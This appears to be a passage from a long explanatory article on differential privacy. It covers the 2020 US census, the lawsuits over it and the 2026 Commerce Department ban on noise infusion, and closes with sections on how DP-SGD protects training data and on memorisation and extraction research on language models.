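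*Policy impacts of statistical uncertainty and privacy* drew simulated numbers of poor children in each district from a bell curve centred on the official estimate, since nobody knows the true number. It then recalculated the funding and added up the losses of the districts that received less than they should have. In their *Technical Comment* on the paper, Cui, Gong and colleagues objected that an extreme estimate is probably extreme partly by chance, so they preferred to move each estimate towards a common value before simulating. If a district's estimated poverty rate is 40% and the average is 20%, moving the estimate a quarter of the way to the average would centre the simulation on 35%.

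| Method | Loss from existing errors | Loss with privacy noise added | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steed and colleagues | $1.058 billion | $1.109 billion | 4.8% |
| Cui and colleagues, pulling towards zero | $1.060 billion | $1.110 billion | 4.7% |
| Cui and colleagues, pulling towards the average | $2.385 billion | $2.429 billion | 1.8% |

Steed, Acquisti and colleagues (2023) called the proposal a valuable improvement in their reply, *Response to comment on Policy impacts of statistical uncertainty and privacy*. The choice of method changes the estimated loss from existing errors by $1.3 billion, while privacy noise adds only $44 million to $51 million. The exact size of that addition is uncertain because it is about as large as the standard errors of the totals. Under all three methods, though, most of the loss comes from existing errors.

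The existing errors particularly disadvantage marginalised groups, and Steed and colleagues found that the privacy noise adds a little to the larger misallocation these errors cause. They also found that changing the funding formula could reduce the unequal effects of both. For example, basing payments on several years of estimates would help with any error that varies independently from year to year.

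This is good evidence that people who oppose adding noise should worry about survey error too. It is weaker evidence about the smallest districts, because large districts account for most of a national dollar total. A district with 30 poor children could lose a large share of its funding without noticeably changing that total.

### Correcting for the noise

Analysts can correct for random noise if they know its variance. Suppose a researcher studies how clinic visits vary with the number of Hispanic residents in a tract. The noise adds variation unrelated to clinic visits, so the relationship looks weaker than it is. If the true variance between tracts is 300 and the noise adds 100, the estimated slope will average 300/400, or 75%, of the real one. Dividing it by 0.75 corrects the bias. According to *Incompatibilities Between Current Practices in Statistical Data Analysis and Differential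 Privacy* (2023), analyses that ignore the noise will be biased or will look more certain than they are.

This correction works with the noisy measurements because the Bureau publishes the variance of the noise for each query. It doesn't work with the final counts, whose errors depend on the surrounding counts and have no simple formula.

The noisy measurements often include several versions of the same figure, which analysts can combine. In an example from McCartan, Simko and Imai's *Making Differential Privacy Work for Census Data Users* (2023), one query gives 204 Hispanic children and 1,812 Hispanic adults, or 2,016 Hispanic residents in total, and another counts Hispanic residents directly. If the two estimates of the total have noise variances of 16 and 4, the best combination gives the more precise one four times as much weight and has a variance of 1/(1/16 + 1/4) = 3.2. To estimate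 a school district's population, McCartan and colleagues keep the noise down by using the largest possible units. They add up the tracts entirely inside the district, then the block groups in the remaining area, and finally the leftover blocks.

At the December 2019 workshop, the Bureau raised the possibility of releasing these measurements, but it did not include them with the redistricting data in 2021. That August, 62 researchers asked for them in an open letter. Justin Phillips, represented by a Harvard legal clinic, requested them under the Freedom of Information Act and sued when the Bureau refused. The two sides settled in April 2023, and the Bureau published the redistricting measurements on June 15 and those for a more detailed census file on October 23.

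Kenny and colleagues correctly say that the Bureau released the measurements after litigation, but they leave out part of the dispute. In *Noisy Measurements Are Important, the Design of Census Products Is Much More Important*, Abowd (2023) points out that the internal files mixed noisy counts with confidential information, so the Bureau had to write new software to separate them. A court later denied Phillips legal fees because it found that the Bureau had intended to publish such files before he sued.

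Using the files takes skill. McCartan and colleagues found that the documentation was about eight pages long and left out the variable codes, which they had to copy from the Bureau's software. The files had an unusual nested format, and many of their areas did not match those the Bureau normally publishes. The redistricting measurements contain about 16 billion statistics, compared with 1.5 billion in the official file, and those for the more detailed file contain 25 trillion. *Incompatibilities Between Current Practices in Statistical Data Analysis and Differential Privacy* adds that most analysts lack the background or computing ability to make the corrections. *Having Confidence in My Confidence Intervals* (2025) describes social scientists who, despite their expertise, could not easily tell how privacy noise affected their later analyses.

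The noise itself is another obstacle. In the 2010 demonstration data, the average error in a block's total population was 39.1 people in the noisy measurements and 4.9 in the final counts. The noisy measurements are better for studying relationships across many places, because an analyst can correct for the noise. For a single small place, the final count is usually more accurate, though its error may be partly systematic. Kenny and colleagues warn that policies based on the noisy measurements alone could affect racial and ethnic groups differently.

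Abowd argues that a better design would make most of this work unnecessary. The detailed file on ethnic groups and tribes has roughly one noisy measurement for each of its 500 million published statistics, so the Bureau could publish nearly all of them directly, with margins of error. The redistricting file could work the same way if users accepted negative numbers. Its counts would then have no bias from post-processing, but the file would lose a useful feature of the current system, which correctly leaves more than 90% of zeros as zeros. The 2021 census of England and Wales had a similar trade-off, although it added noise by a method other than differential privacy. Removing the negative numbers biased its small counts slightly upwards.

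### Coarsening and suppression in small communities

Since June 2026, the Bureau has had to prefer coarsening for new products and use suppression only as a last resort. Both methods can avoid random error, but they remove information, and small groups lose the most. Quinterno, in *Federal Policy Will Limit the Public Data Available to NC Communities*, gives the example of a block with one Asian American household. An exact count could reveal the household's data, but withholding the count would leave the town without the information. The Bureau may also have to withhold other numbers so that readers can't work out the missing one by subtraction.

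Rounding also creates errors. Rounding to the nearest ten turns a group of four into zero, an error of 100%, and a group of 2,004 into 2,000, an error of 0.2%. Three groups of 14 each round to 10, which gives a sum of 30, but their actual total of 42 rounds to 40.

Reporting a count as a range can also hide more than adding noise does. Suppose two people die in a tribe of 75. If the Bureau reports the population as 50 to 99, the death rate could be anywhere from 2.0% to 4.0%. A noisy count of 75 with a margin of 11 gives a range of 2.3% to 3.1%. A narrower population range would be more useful but would also reveal more, so this example does not show that noise is always better for the same level of protection.

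Combining areas or groups makes the totals more reliable but hides differences within them. If a tribe of 60 people appears only in a combined category of 1,000, no later analysis can recover its death rate. The 2010 cut-off of 100 would have left that tribe out, as would a return to such a cut-off. The detailed 2020 file would have included the tribe's total with a margin of error.

How much detail small communities lose will depend on rules the Bureau has yet to work out. Mather, in *What Does "Coarsening" Look Like?*, notes that agencies have generally combined coarsening with other protections rather than relying on it as the main one. In North Carolina, 59% of incorporated municipalities have 2,500 or fewer residents. Quinterno expects such places to lose much of their social and economic data, including the population figures they need to calculate cancer rates.

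## Court challenges and the 2026 ban on noise

No court has decided whether the Census Bureau broke the law when it added noise to the 2020 census. Alabama sued before the Bureau published the redistricting data, and a group of Florida Republicans sued after the deadline. The Commerce Department, which oversees the Bureau, ended the practice with an administrative order on June 4, 2026.

### Alabama's lawsuit

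Alabama, one of its congressmen and two residents sued in March 2021. They objected that the Bureau would deliver the redistricting data months after the March 31 legal deadline, and that the data would contain noise. The state argued that federal law entitled it to the real population counts for the areas it had asked about. It also argued that noisy counts would make its new districts unequal and give some residents' votes less weight.

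On June 29, 2021, a three-judge court found the injury from noise too speculative to give Alabama standing. Standing in federal court requires an injury that the defendant caused and that the court can remedy. The Bureau had not released the final data, so nobody could say how far off the count for any district would be. The judges also refused to order an earlier release. The Bureau published the data on August 12, and Alabama dropped the case in September.

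Even with the published data, an injury would have been hard to prove. A voter who thought noise had made her district too large would have had to compare its published population with the confidential one, which only the Bureau can see. After June 2023, an expert could have estimated the difference from the noisy measurements, but for a congressional district it would probably have been tiny. A court might still have accepted such a small injury, because the equal-population rule is so strict for these districts.

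### Did noise cost Florida two House seats?

Two Republican groups in Florida brought the next challenge in September 2025, with lawyers from America First Legal, a conservative legal organisation. Byron Donalds, a Republican congressman from Florida, joined them that November. The University of South Florida College Republicans' *Second Amended Complaint* (2025) challenged differential privacy and group quarters imputation, which the Bureau had used to estimate the number of residents at dormitories, nursing homes and similar places that had reported none. The plaintiffs alleged that the two methods together had deprived Florida of two House seats and two Electoral College votes.

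Differential privacy cannot have changed how House seats were divided among the states, because seats depend on each state's total population and the Bureau published those totals without noise. Schneider reports in *Young Republicans challenge 2020 census results as part of wider GOP attack* that Terri Ann Lowenthal, a census consultant and former congressional staffer, made the same point. Imputation, unlike the noise, can change a state's total.

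The figure of two seats came from a calculation about people the census had missed, not from a measurement of the effect of noise. After each census, the Bureau runs a separate survey to estimate how many people it left out or counted by mistake. After the 2020 census, this survey suggested that the Bureau had undercounted Florida by 3.48%, or about 760,000 people. The American Redistricting Project, a nonprofit, then adjusted every state's population to match the survey's estimates, and Florida had two more seats in the adjusted count.

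The formula for allocating seats shows how large an error would have to be to matter. Every state gets one seat, and the other 385 go one at a time to the state with the highest priority value:

priority value = state population / √(n × (n − 1))

Here n is the number of seats the state would have after receiving the next one. Florida had 28 seats, so its value for a 29th was about 21.57 million divided by 28.5, or 757,000. Minnesota won the last seat with a value of about 763,000. The plaintiffs' later filing, the University of South Florida College Republicans' *Third Amended Complaint* (2026), put Florida's shortfall at 171,561 people. New York, which was next in line for a seat, fell short by 89 people.

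Even if the Bureau had added noise to the state totals, the noise in each would have had a standard deviation of only one or two people, too small to give an extra seat to New York, let alone to Florida.

Other parts of the case against differential privacy were also weak. The plaintiffs alleged that the census had added about 2.5 million "phantom people" to certain states, mostly Democratic ones. Their source had compared the census with an earlier population estimate, so the difference would include any errors in that estimate. The plaintiffs also wrote that differential privacy had produced negative populations, but the TopDown Algorithm removed negative numbers before publication.

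The plaintiffs also argued that because the Bureau drew its noise at random from a probability distribution, the method was a form of sampling, which federal law forbids for allocating House seats. But sampling usually means estimating a population from part of it, and the algorithm used every record in the confidential file.

### Noise in the redistricting data

The plaintiffs had a better argument about redistricting, because those counts did contain noise. Section 209 of a 1997 appropriations law lets people sue over the unlawful use of a "statistical method" to determine population for apportionment or redistricting. The definition of that term covers any statistical procedure that adds or subtracts counts "as a result of statistical inference".

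The TopDown Algorithm moved people between blocks and used least squares to estimate the published counts from noisy ones, which looks like statistical inference. In its favour, the Bureau had already finished the enumeration and was protecting the results, not correcting them, and the random noise was not inferred from anything.

Even if the algorithm fits the definition, section 209 allows suits only over methods that violate the Constitution or some other law. The ban on sampling applies to the apportionment of seats among states, so the plaintiffs would have needed another rule that forbids noise in redistricting data. They pointed to the constitutional requirement of an "actual Enumeration", but that clause also concerns how many seats each state receives. No court has ruled on any of these arguments.

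### Two dismissals and an appeal

Three judges of the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida first dismissed the case on February 3, 2026, because the plaintiffs had sued too late. In their *Opinion & Order* (2026), they applied a four-year time limit that starts when the conduct occurs. The Bureau used both methods no later than August 12, 2021, when it released the redistricting data, so the time limit expired on August 12, 2025. The plaintiffs sued 34 days later. In a footnote, the judges left open whether the plaintiffs had shown any link between the two methods and Florida's undercount.

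The judges allowed the plaintiffs to file a new complaint, which left out differential privacy. It challenged the Bureau's use of imputation in general and claimed one lost seat instead of two. The plaintiffs noted that 10.9 million people, or 3.4% of the census count, were whole-person imputations, meaning the Bureau had a record for a person but had to fill in all the characteristics. The 2010 figure was about 6 million. The plaintiffs also changed the legal basis of the case to the Administrative Procedure Act, the general law for contesting agency decisions, which has a six-year limit for filing suit.

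The Alliance for Retired Americans and two students in university housing had also joined the case to defend the census. Many of the Alliance's members live in nursing homes and assisted living. In the *Intervenors' Motion to Dismiss Plaintiffs' Third Amended Complaint* (2026), the three parties argued that the plaintiffs had substantially changed their legal theory but still had not shown that the Bureau's methods had reduced Florida's population count.

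The judges agreed and dismissed the case for good on July 7. The U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida's second *Opinion & Order* (2026) found that the plaintiffs lacked standing. Florida's whole-person imputation rate was 3.6%, compared with 3.4% nationally, so removing the imputed people would probably have worsened its relative undercount. A remedy was also impractical. By then, 44 states had redrawn their congressional districts, voters had elected two Congresses from the new maps, and the Bureau would have had to find 18.8 million people it had missed six years earlier. The judges added that the claims were too late.

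In the July ruling, the judges rejected Donalds's claim that inaccurate census figures had harmed his work in Congress, because he had not identified a single vote that he would have cast differently with better figures. A researcher or town official suing over noise would probably have to show a similar consequence, not just that a published number was wrong.

Cases under section 209 go directly from the three-judge court to the Supreme Court. In their *Jurisdictional Statement* (2026), the Florida plaintiffs argued that the ruling makes meaningful relief under the law almost impossible. The argument has some merit, since Alabama had sued too early and they had sued too late. However, they had four years between the release of the redistricting data and the deadline to challenge differential privacy, and did not sue in that time.

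The Trump administration and its political opponents both asked the Supreme Court to uphold the dismissal. The National Redistricting Foundation, which is affiliated with the Democratic Party's redistricting committee, is directing and paying for the retirees and students' case. Its director calls the lawsuit a "backdoor attempt to force a mid-decade census count" (Pedroso, 2026, *ICYMI*). The Department of Justice's *Motion of the Federal Appellees to Affirm* presents only two questions: whether the plaintiffs have standing to challenge imputation and whether they sued in time.

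The U.S. Supreme Court was due to consider the appeal in *University of South Florida College Republicans v. Lutnick* (2026) at its conference of November 13, 2026, according to the docket, which showed no decision as of November 28. Differential privacy is no longer part of the case, so even a victory for the plaintiffs would not settle whether the noise was lawful.

### What the Commerce Department banned

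In December 2025, the Commerce Department was still opposing the Florida plaintiffs in court, and its *Defendants' Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion for Summary Judgment* defended differential privacy as a method of disclosure avoidance. The department banned the method less than six months later.

The ban is in the Department of Commerce's *Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products* (2026), also known as Department Administrative Order 216-26. The order covers the Census Bureau and the Bureau of Economic Analysis, which produces the figures for gross domestic product. It sorts disclosure avoidance into three categories and ranks them:

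- Coarsening, which includes rounding, grouping and giving ranges, is the preferred method for every product.
- Suppression is a last resort, for cases where the law prohibits coarsening or where coarsening would make a product largely inaccurate or unusable.
- "Noise infusion shall not be used for any statistical product."

The order defines noise infusion as "modifying a dataset by adding random values, or noise, to certain entries". This clearly covers the 2020 system but less clearly covers swapping, which exchanges real records without adding anything to them. The Census Bureau's *Understanding the New Disclosure Avoidance Policy* describes noise infusion more broadly, as any random change to data values, and includes swapping and synthetic data.

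The Bureau therefore cannot return to swapping, the method it used from 1990 to 2010. The Florida plaintiffs had contrasted differential privacy with traditional methods that did not change aggregate counts, and swapping was the main one.

The broad reading probably also rules out random rounding. For example, a count of 13 might become 15 with 60% probability and 10 with 40% probability, so that the published number averages 13. Ordinary rounding, which always turns 13 into the same number, is still allowed.

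### The clause that preserves other law

One clause bars any interpretation of the order that conflicts with the Constitution, a statute or a regulation. In theory, this clause could bring noise back if nothing else satisfied the law. Title 13 alone would not bring it back, because the Bureau can always protect an answer by withholding the figure. A conflict would arise only if another law required the Bureau to publish a figure that it could not safely release without noise.

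The redistricting data come closest to such a case. Federal law requires the Bureau to give states population counts for the areas they request, which can be very small. Because the requirement covers only population counts, the Bureau could supply block totals and publish race data just for larger areas.

This would make the district populations exact again, as they were under swapping. It would also make it harder to show that a minority could form a majority in a district, or to study polarised voting in small precincts. Exact totals can also reveal confidential answers, because the population of a block with only one household is the number of people in that home.

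The order also requires the directors of the two agencies to work with the department's lawyers on a "full and individualized evaluation" of the laws that apply to each product. These evaluations may prove as important as the ban, since Title 13 leaves room for interpretation. If the lawyers adopt a strict standard, the Bureau will have to remove a lot of detail. A looser standard would let it publish more but expose more people to the kind of attack its staff simulated.

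### How the Bureau is carrying out the order

The ban applies only to new products, so the published 2020 census stays as it is. The Bureau can also make new tables from internal files that already contain noise, as long as it adds no more. Outside researchers who work with confidential data at the Bureau's research centres may still use other methods in their own reports, and employees may do so in working papers and journal articles, if they state that the views are their own. The table shows the Bureau's plans for its main products.

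| Product | Effect of the order |
|---|---|
| 2030 census | Demonstration data in mid-2027, then public comment |
| American Community Survey | Gradual change to new methods, complete by 2029 |
| Other surveys of households and people | Many use noise, so the Bureau will assess the risks and look for replacements |
| Economic indicators | Mostly unaffected, because they use suppression, but the Quarterly Financial Report must return to it |
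| County Business Patterns | Has used noise in the past, and the Bureau is exploring alternatives |
| Job statistics based on state unemployment insurance records | Noise continues where agreements with states require it, until the Bureau updates them |

The plan for the American Community Survey is hard to reconcile with the order, which has no transition period and requires every product released from now on to comply. The Bureau publishes new results from the survey every year, on subjects such as income, education and housing. The plan is for a gradual change that ends in 2029, which suggests that some new results will contain noise for up to three years after the ban.

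### The case for the order

Supporters of the order can reasonably argue that the Commerce Secretary, rather than the Bureau, should decide how much accuracy to give up for privacy. Statisticians can calculate how much accuracy is lost at a given level of privacy, but not whether the trade is worthwhile. The Bureau's internal policy committee made that choice in 2021 when it set the privacy-loss budget. Congress, however, gave authority over the census to the Secretary, who answers to the President and can be called before Congress. An order that makes accuracy the "primary objective" puts the decision in public view, under the name of an official whom voters can hold responsible, at least indirectly.

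The Bureau also gives public trust as a reason, acknowledging concerns that noise had made its statistics "less accurate and less trustworthy". Deliberately changing correct numbers is hard to explain to the public. The Florida plaintiffs described the census as counting "imaginary people instead of real Americans", and such charges are easier to believe when a published table shows a block with more occupied homes than residents.

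But trust also depends on confidentiality, and many people worried about it before the 2020 census. Neither the department nor its critics have shown whether noise in the published figures or a greater risk of disclosure would reduce participation more.

The argument about accuracy is weaker, because the order bans a method regardless of how large its errors are. In tests of the 2020 system, the average error in a census tract's total population was 1.9 people. Rounding the total to the nearest ten would produce an average error of 2.5 people, yet the order favors rounding. With rounding, though, readers know that the number is within five of the truth, and anyone can understand how it works. The Bureau could also leave the total exact and coarsen only the details.

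For small areas, the comparison depends on how much detail the Bureau removes. A table that combines a village with its neighbours might suit someone studying the whole county but would be useless to the village council.

### The case against

Critics argue that the order will either leave people's answers exposed or remove much of the detail that makes the census useful. Cynthia Dwork, one of the inventors of differential privacy, has called the situation a privacy emergency. Her example of the breweries and bottling firms shows why withholding single figures is not always enough. On October 1, 2026, she was on a panel at Harvard about preserving public access to census data (Hardy, 2026, in *Counted*).

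Coarsening makes such calculations harder but does not rule them out. Suppose the Bureau rounds every count for a small town to the nearest ten and publishes 120 residents, of whom 30 are children and 80 are adults. Taken separately, these figures mean that the town has 115 to 124 residents, 25 to 34 children and 75 to 84 adults. But the children and adults together cannot exceed 34 + 84 = 118, so the total must be between 115 and 118. That means there are 31 to 34 children and 81 to 84 adults. Each range has shrunk from ten possible values to four, and further tables could narrow them more.

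A single figure rounded to the nearest ten can also reveal someone's answer with certainty. If a reader knows that 14 people on a block belong to some group and wonders whether a neighbour is the fifteenth, the published figure will be 10 if she is not and 20 if she is. If the reader knows of only 12 others, the figure will be 10 either way. How well rounding protects the neighbour therefore depends on the other residents and on what the reader already knows. Differential privacy limits what the reader can learn in both cases.

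The order also provides no way to add up the risk from different products. It requires a legal evaluation of each product, but each of the beer tables would pass on its own. The Bureau could still test groups of products together by attacking them itself, as it did with the 2010 tables. Such a test can find weaknesses but cannot prove that none remain, whereas a privacy-loss budget covers attacks nobody has thought of yet.

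Many data users worry more about losing detail than about disclosure. Their fear is reasonable, since the Bureau's old suppression rules could have removed most of the block-level redistricting tables. But this fear did not lead all users to oppose the ban. Some of the system's strongest critics were demographers who used small-area data and thought noise had already damaged it.

### Both sides and Title 13

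Title 13 does not require differential privacy, and by its own judgement the Bureau complied with the law for decades using other methods. But the law forbids the Bureau from publishing identifiable answers, even to improve accuracy. The order is therefore compatible with Title 13 only if the Bureau coarsens and suppresses enough data to keep people from being identified.

The Commerce Secretary may decide how much detail to publish, but Congress has barred everyone, including the Secretary, from publishing data from which a reader can identify a particular person's answers. This limit weakens the idea that accuracy is simply a policy choice for accountable officials. If Bureau employees think a planned table would identify a person's answers, they still have their own legal duty, even if the department orders them to publish it.

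Title 13 is also a problem for the critics. If it bars any publication that lets an outsider infer someone's answer with high confidence, the 2020 system may not have met that standard for everyone either, because its total privacy-loss budget in theory allowed a well-informed attacker considerable success. The 2020 system is easier to defend on practical grounds. In the simulated attacks, it protected unusual residents far better than swapping did, while keeping more detail than the old suppression rules would have.

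Nobody can yet make the same comparison for the new approach, because the Bureau has not chosen its rules for coarsening. Until the Bureau publishes something under the order, a lawsuit against the ban would probably face the same problem as Alabama's, because neither respondents nor data users could show a specific injury.

### Preparing for 2030

The mid-2027 demonstration data will be the first real test of the new rules. If the Bureau applies them to earlier census records, outsiders will be able to measure the loss of detail and try to reconstruct the underlying answers. They will have almost three years to do so before the 2030 count, whereas the first demonstration data for 2020 came out in October 2019, less than six months before census day. The Bureau says the order has "shifted the research agenda" for 2030, and it plans to use comments on the 2027 data to decide what to test.

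Other products may be late in the meantime. The Bureau says it is trying to minimise delays, especially for high-priority data, but warns that the change will require trade-offs and resources. While preparing for the census, its staff must also assess the disclosure risks of many household surveys and find new methods for them.

There is also a proposal, not required by the order, to drop the questions about race from the 2030 census. This would remove the characteristic that the Bureau's simulated attack tried to infer, but it would also leave courts, mapmakers and health researchers without new census counts by race at any level of detail.

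## How a model is trained with differential privacy

The Census Bureau added noise to counts before publishing them, while a developer who trains an AI model with differential privacy adds noise to the training calculations and then releases the model. The standard method is differentially private stochastic gradient descent (DP-SGD), and its usual form comes from *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy* (Abadi et al., 2016).

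### Why models memorise records

A neural network computes its output using adjustable numbers called parameters, often billions of them. At each training step, a program takes a batch of records and measures the model's error on them, called the loss. It then calculates the gradient, a list with one number per parameter that shows how the loss would change if that parameter rose slightly, and moves every parameter a little in the direction that reduces the loss. This is how language models learn to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word.

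This procedure does not separate general patterns from facts about one person, because learning either can reduce the loss. Learning the format of phone numbers does so on many records, and storing one person's number does so on the record that contains it. *On the Effectiveness of Membership Inference in Targeted Data Extraction* (2025) summarises earlier experiments in which memorisation grew with model size, the number of times a text was repeated and the amount of context in the prompt. Medical records often repeat text because clinicians copy it from one visit's note into the next.

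Researchers measure memorisation in two main ways. In extraction, they try to get a model to reproduce its training text. In membership inference, they try to work out whether a particular record was in the training data, and differential privacy limits how well this can work.

Extraction can succeed even with commercial models. *Extracting books from production language models* (2026) reports recovering thousands of nearly verbatim words of a Harry Potter novel from each of four. But a model can also complete a passage that was not in its training data if the passage is predictable enough. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) therefore compares training passages with similar passages from outside the training data. The model OLMo 2 correctly produced the next ten tokens for 7.5% of the Wikipedia passages it had trained on and for about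 1.8% of the others, so roughly a quarter of the apparent extractions were not evidence of memorisation. The Bureau's simulated attack needed the same correction for lucky guesses.

The evidence from medical records is more worrying. *Memorization in Large Language Models in Medicine* (Li, Qian and colleagues, 2025) reports that models trained on 10,000 hospital records regenerated 3,192 items of protected health information. *Clinically Grounded Privacy Evaluation of Medical LMs* (Ronaghi, Tonekaboni and colleagues, 2026) describes a model trained on 378,035 notes about 26,948 patients, all of whom had at least one sensitive diagnosis. When given only public facts about a patient, such as age and occupation, the model revealed diagnoses no better than chance. But 95.9% of its outputs repeated text from the patient's notes when the prompt included the details found in an appointment reminder.

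With those details, the model's outputs also distinguished patients with a recorded abortion from other patients. In random pairs of one patient from each group, the patient with the recorded abortion ranked higher 91% of the time. The figure for HIV was 82%. However, 36% of the repeated text was template wording that revealed nothing about the patient.

Membership inference is harder when a model sees each record only once. *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) describes training more than 4,000 models to calibrate one of the strongest known attacks. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the attack scored below 0.7 under typical training conditions. In one test, training on half the data twice instead of all of it once raised the score from 0.62 to 0.74. The largest model tested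 had a billion parameters, which is small by current standards. The study found no correlation between membership inference and extraction, so a model that resists one may still be vulnerable to the other.

### One step of DP-SGD

DP-SGD changes ordinary training so that no single record can have much influence on any step. Each step works as follows:

1. Draw a batch at random, including each of the N records with probability q, so that the expected batch size is L = qN.
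2. Calculate a separate gradient gᵢ for each record in the batch.
3. Clip each gradient, which means shrinking it to length C if it is longer than that.
4. Add up the clipped gradients, and add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σC to the total for each parameter.
5. Divide by L, multiply by a small learning rate η, and subtract the result from the parameters θ.

As a formula, where ‖gᵢ‖ is the length of the gradient:

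new θ = θ − (η/L) × [Σ gᵢ × min(1, C/‖gᵢ‖) + noise]

Suppose a model has two parameters, the batch has three records, and C and σ are both 1.

| Record | Gradient | Length | Clipped gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | (3, 4) | 5 | (0.6, 0.8) |
| Second | (0.6, 0) | 0.6 | (0.6, 0) |
| Third | (0, −0.8) | 0.8 | (0, −0.8) |

The clipped gradients add up to (1.2, 0). If the noise is (0.3, −0.6), the total becomes (1.5, −0.6), and dividing by an L of 3 gives (0.5, −0.2). With a learning rate of 0.1, the parameters change by −0.05 and +0.02. Ordinary training would have changed them by −0.12 and −0.11, mostly because of the first record.

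Just as one resident can change a census count by at most 1, one record can change the clipped total by at most C, so the noise can be set in proportion to C. Without clipping, a gradient could be any length, and no fixed amount of noise would be enough to hide one record's effect. But clipping also removes four-fifths of the first record's influence, which matters if most records with long gradients come from one group.

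### Batches, steps and noise

Privacy losses add up over the steps, as they do over census tables. A record in the batch has a loss of ρ = 1/(2σ²) at that step. Abadi and colleagues give an example with σ = 4, a 1% chance of inclusion in each batch, 10,000 steps and δ = 10⁻⁵. The table compares their result with two cases calculated with the census's conversion formula.

| A record's part in training | Total ε |
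|---|---|
| It is in every batch | 432 |
| It is in 100 batches, and the attacker knows which | 15 |
| It has a 1% chance of being in each batch, and the attacker does not know which | 1.26 |

On average, a record in the last row is also in 100 batches. The ε is much smaller because the attacker doesn't know which ones. Abadi and colleagues devised a more precise way to account for this uncertainty. The best earlier method gave an ε of 9.34 for the same training run.

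They also proved that, for a given budget, σ need only grow in proportion to q√T, where T is the number of steps. Twice the noise is therefore enough for four times as many steps.

The noise in the averaged gradient has standard deviation σC/L, so it shrinks as the batch size L grows. When σ and C are both 1, the standard deviation is 0.01 for a batch of 100 and 0.001 for a batch of 1,000. Lowering σ is a poor substitute for a larger batch because it raises the privacy loss of a record in the batch from ρ = 0.5 at σ = 1 to ρ = 8 at σ = 0.25.

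But large batches require more computation. Every record in a batch needs its own gradient, so training takes about L × T gradient calculations, and a batch ten times as large needs ten times as many calculations if the number of steps stays the same. Developers can process a large batch in pieces to save memory, but this doesn't reduce the number of calculations.

Increasing the batch size reduces the noise in the average only up to a point. A larger batch includes each record more often, and once the rule about q√T applies, σ has to grow as fast as L, so the noise stops falling. The developer can then reduce it further only by taking fewer steps, clipping more tightly, accepting a larger ε or collecting more data. With ten times as many records and the same number of steps, the noise is a tenth as large, so large datasets have the same advantage as large areas in the census.

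### The unit of privacy

A differential privacy guarantee protects one unit of data, and the developer chooses the unit. In the census, the unit was a person, and each person had one record. In language-model training, the unit is often a stretch of text, and one person may have written thousands of such stretches.

Chua, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Privacy Unit! User-Level Differential Privacy for Language Model Fine-Tuning*, studied emails from the energy company Enron, with 240,173 in the training set. The median sender had written two, the average was 13.2, and one sender had written 5,049. If removing one email changes the probability of any output by a factor of at most e^ε, removing k emails can change it by up to e^(kε). A guarantee of ε = 1 per email therefore weakens to ε = 2 for the median sender and ε = 5,049 for the most prolific one, who gets effectively no protection.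 The failure probability δ also grows, and for ten emails at ε = 1 it can be about 12,800 times as large as for one.

Patients in the study by Ronaghi and colleagues had an average of 14 notes each. If the developer had protected each note with ε = 1, the same calculation would give a patient with 14 notes a weaker guarantee of ε = 14. Tighter calculations exist for DP-SGD, but a diagnosis repeated in every note would still get much weaker protection than one mentioned once.

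A developer can protect people instead of records in two ways. One is to cap the number of records from each person and add enough noise to protect a group of that size. The other is to draw people at random, average the gradients of each person's records, and clip that average. A sender with 5,049 emails can then have no more influence on a training step than a sender with one.

Chua and colleagues measured how the cap on emails per sender affected a small language model's perplexity, which is lower when the model predicts text better. Without differential privacy, raising the cap from two to ten lowered perplexity from 23.0 to 19.5. With ε = 1 per sender, perplexity was 35.7 with a cap of two, 34.3 with five and 35.2 with ten. A higher cap provides more text to learn from but also requires more noise.

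Protecting everything a person has written may not protect that person's secrets, because other people may write about them. *It's My Data Too* (Ganesh, McKenna and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an email in which Alice tells Bob she hopes his recovery from surgery is going well. If the developer assigns each email only to its sender, the guarantee for Bob's data does not cover this one.

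Ganesh and colleagues propose assigning each email to its sender and all its recipients. The guarantee then covers the text of every email a person sent or received, but not who wrote to whom. This reduces the number of emails developers can use. In their example, four people exchange five emails, and Bob sent or received four of them. If each person may appear in at most two training emails, only three of the five can stay. For large collections, finding the biggest usable set is computationally hard, so they use an approximate method that tends to keep emails with few recipients.

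This approach still misses people who are mentioned in an email but neither sent nor received it. *What Does it Mean for a Language Model to Preserve Privacy?* (Brown, Lee and colleagues, 2022) describes an Enron employee who emailed his wife's social security number to a colleague. She did not work at Enron, so no list of senders and recipients would connect the number to her. In another of its examples, Alice tells Bob about her divorce and Bob tells Charlie. Removing every conversation Alice took part in would leave Bob's message to Charlie in the data.

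A developer could in theory make each secret the unit of privacy, but would first have to find every passage that mentions that secret. Brown and colleagues conclude that developers should train language models on text that people meant to make public. That would exclude most medical and workplace records, where differential privacy could be most useful. A more modest conclusion is that the guarantee suits data in which each person's information stays in that person's own records, as it mostly does in a census.

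### Public pretraining and private fine-tuning

Training a large model entirely with DP-SGD greatly reduces its accuracy, so developers often pretrain it on public data and use DP-SGD only for fine-tuning, a shorter second stage on sensitive records. *Position* (Tramèr, Kamath and Carlini, 2022) gives an example from ImageNet, a standard test of image recognition. Models trained from scratch with ε = 8 reached an accuracy of about 39%, while a model pretrained on four billion web images reached 86.8% with ε = 1.

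The guarantee covers only the fine-tuning data. Tramèr and colleagues imagine a company that fine-tunes the language model GPT-2 on its customers' messages with ε = 0.1. A man called Peter W. types his name, and the model fills in his phone number. The company can truthfully reply that it kept its privacy promise, because the number came from the pretraining data. Peter W. is a real person, and GPT-2 did memorise his number, which he had once included in a report to the government.

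Public pretraining data are similar to the census invariants, because the privacy accounting leaves both out. But the Bureau published a short list of invariants, while a web-scale dataset can contain private conversations that someone else posted. Later training may not remove what the model has memorised. Li, Qian and colleagues found that up to 87% of the content that models memorised while training on medical text remained after fine-tuning, though that fine-tuning was not private. Tramèr and colleagues worry that describing models pretrained on public data as private could damage trust in differential privacy where an agency applies it to all the data, and they give the US census as an example.

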